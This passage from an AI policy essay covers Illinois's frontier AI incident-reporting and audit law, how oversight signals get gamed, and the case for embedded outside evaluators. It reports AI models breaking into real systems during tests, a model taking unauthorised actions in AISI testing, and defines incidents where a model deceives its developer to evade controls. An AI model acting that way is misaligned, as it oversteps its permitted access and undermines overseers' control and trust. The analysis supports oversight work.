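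| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, leaves out most near misses. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists four kinds of incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

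The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it might not have qualified as a reportable incident. Under a similar rule, a ferry company would have to report a capsize but not a lorry that broke loose on board.

Illinois companies must send their reports to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the FAA in 1975, the attorney general both receives reports and enforces the rules, but in Illinois reporting is compulsory, so failing to report is itself an offence. Fines may get companies to report disasters they can't hide, but they also give companies a reason to read the definition narrowly in doubtful cases. A voluntary scheme for near misses, run by a body with no power to punish, could cover what the law leaves out.

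The Illinois auditor must be competent in AI safety and have no financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay until 2028 gives developers time to prepare. Companies could also revise their frameworks for two more years before the first compulsory audit.

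### How signals fail, and who should collect them

Any of these signals can mislead a board if the people who want a looser rule control it.

| Signal | How people can game it | How it can go silent | Who should collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Call them routine faults | Staff fear punishment, or nobody reads the logs | A body that can't punish the people who report |
| Stress tests | Choose mild conditions | The regulator tests less often | Testers who choose the conditions themselves |
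| Audits | Write a rule that is easy to follow | The company restricts what auditors see | Auditors whom the company can't dismiss |
| Capability thresholds | Test weakly, or redefine the threshold | Every new model passes, so the test says nothing new | Outside testers with access throughout development |
| Staged trials | Pick unusually safe participants | The comparison group gets the looser rule too | Someone who gains nothing from the result |

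A company can miss incidents without being dishonest. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. A count of the company's known incidents that spring would have been zero, although the evidence was already in its files. Its audits before release hadn't warned of such serious misbehaviour either.

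Outside evaluators can also lose their access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its tests. Anthropic may have had another reason, since it was then offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. But an evaluator that tests by invitation can lose access just after finding a problem, so a contract or law should guarantee its right to test.

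Outside evaluators need access during development, as well as to the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the timing of the breach supports its argument.

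Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its view of what is normal, as NASA's reviewers did. Rotating them and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to would help. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, redacting only details that would be dangerous to reveal. Staff should report near misses to a separate body, because engineers are less likely to admit a mistake to someone who also decides whether the company's next model can be released.
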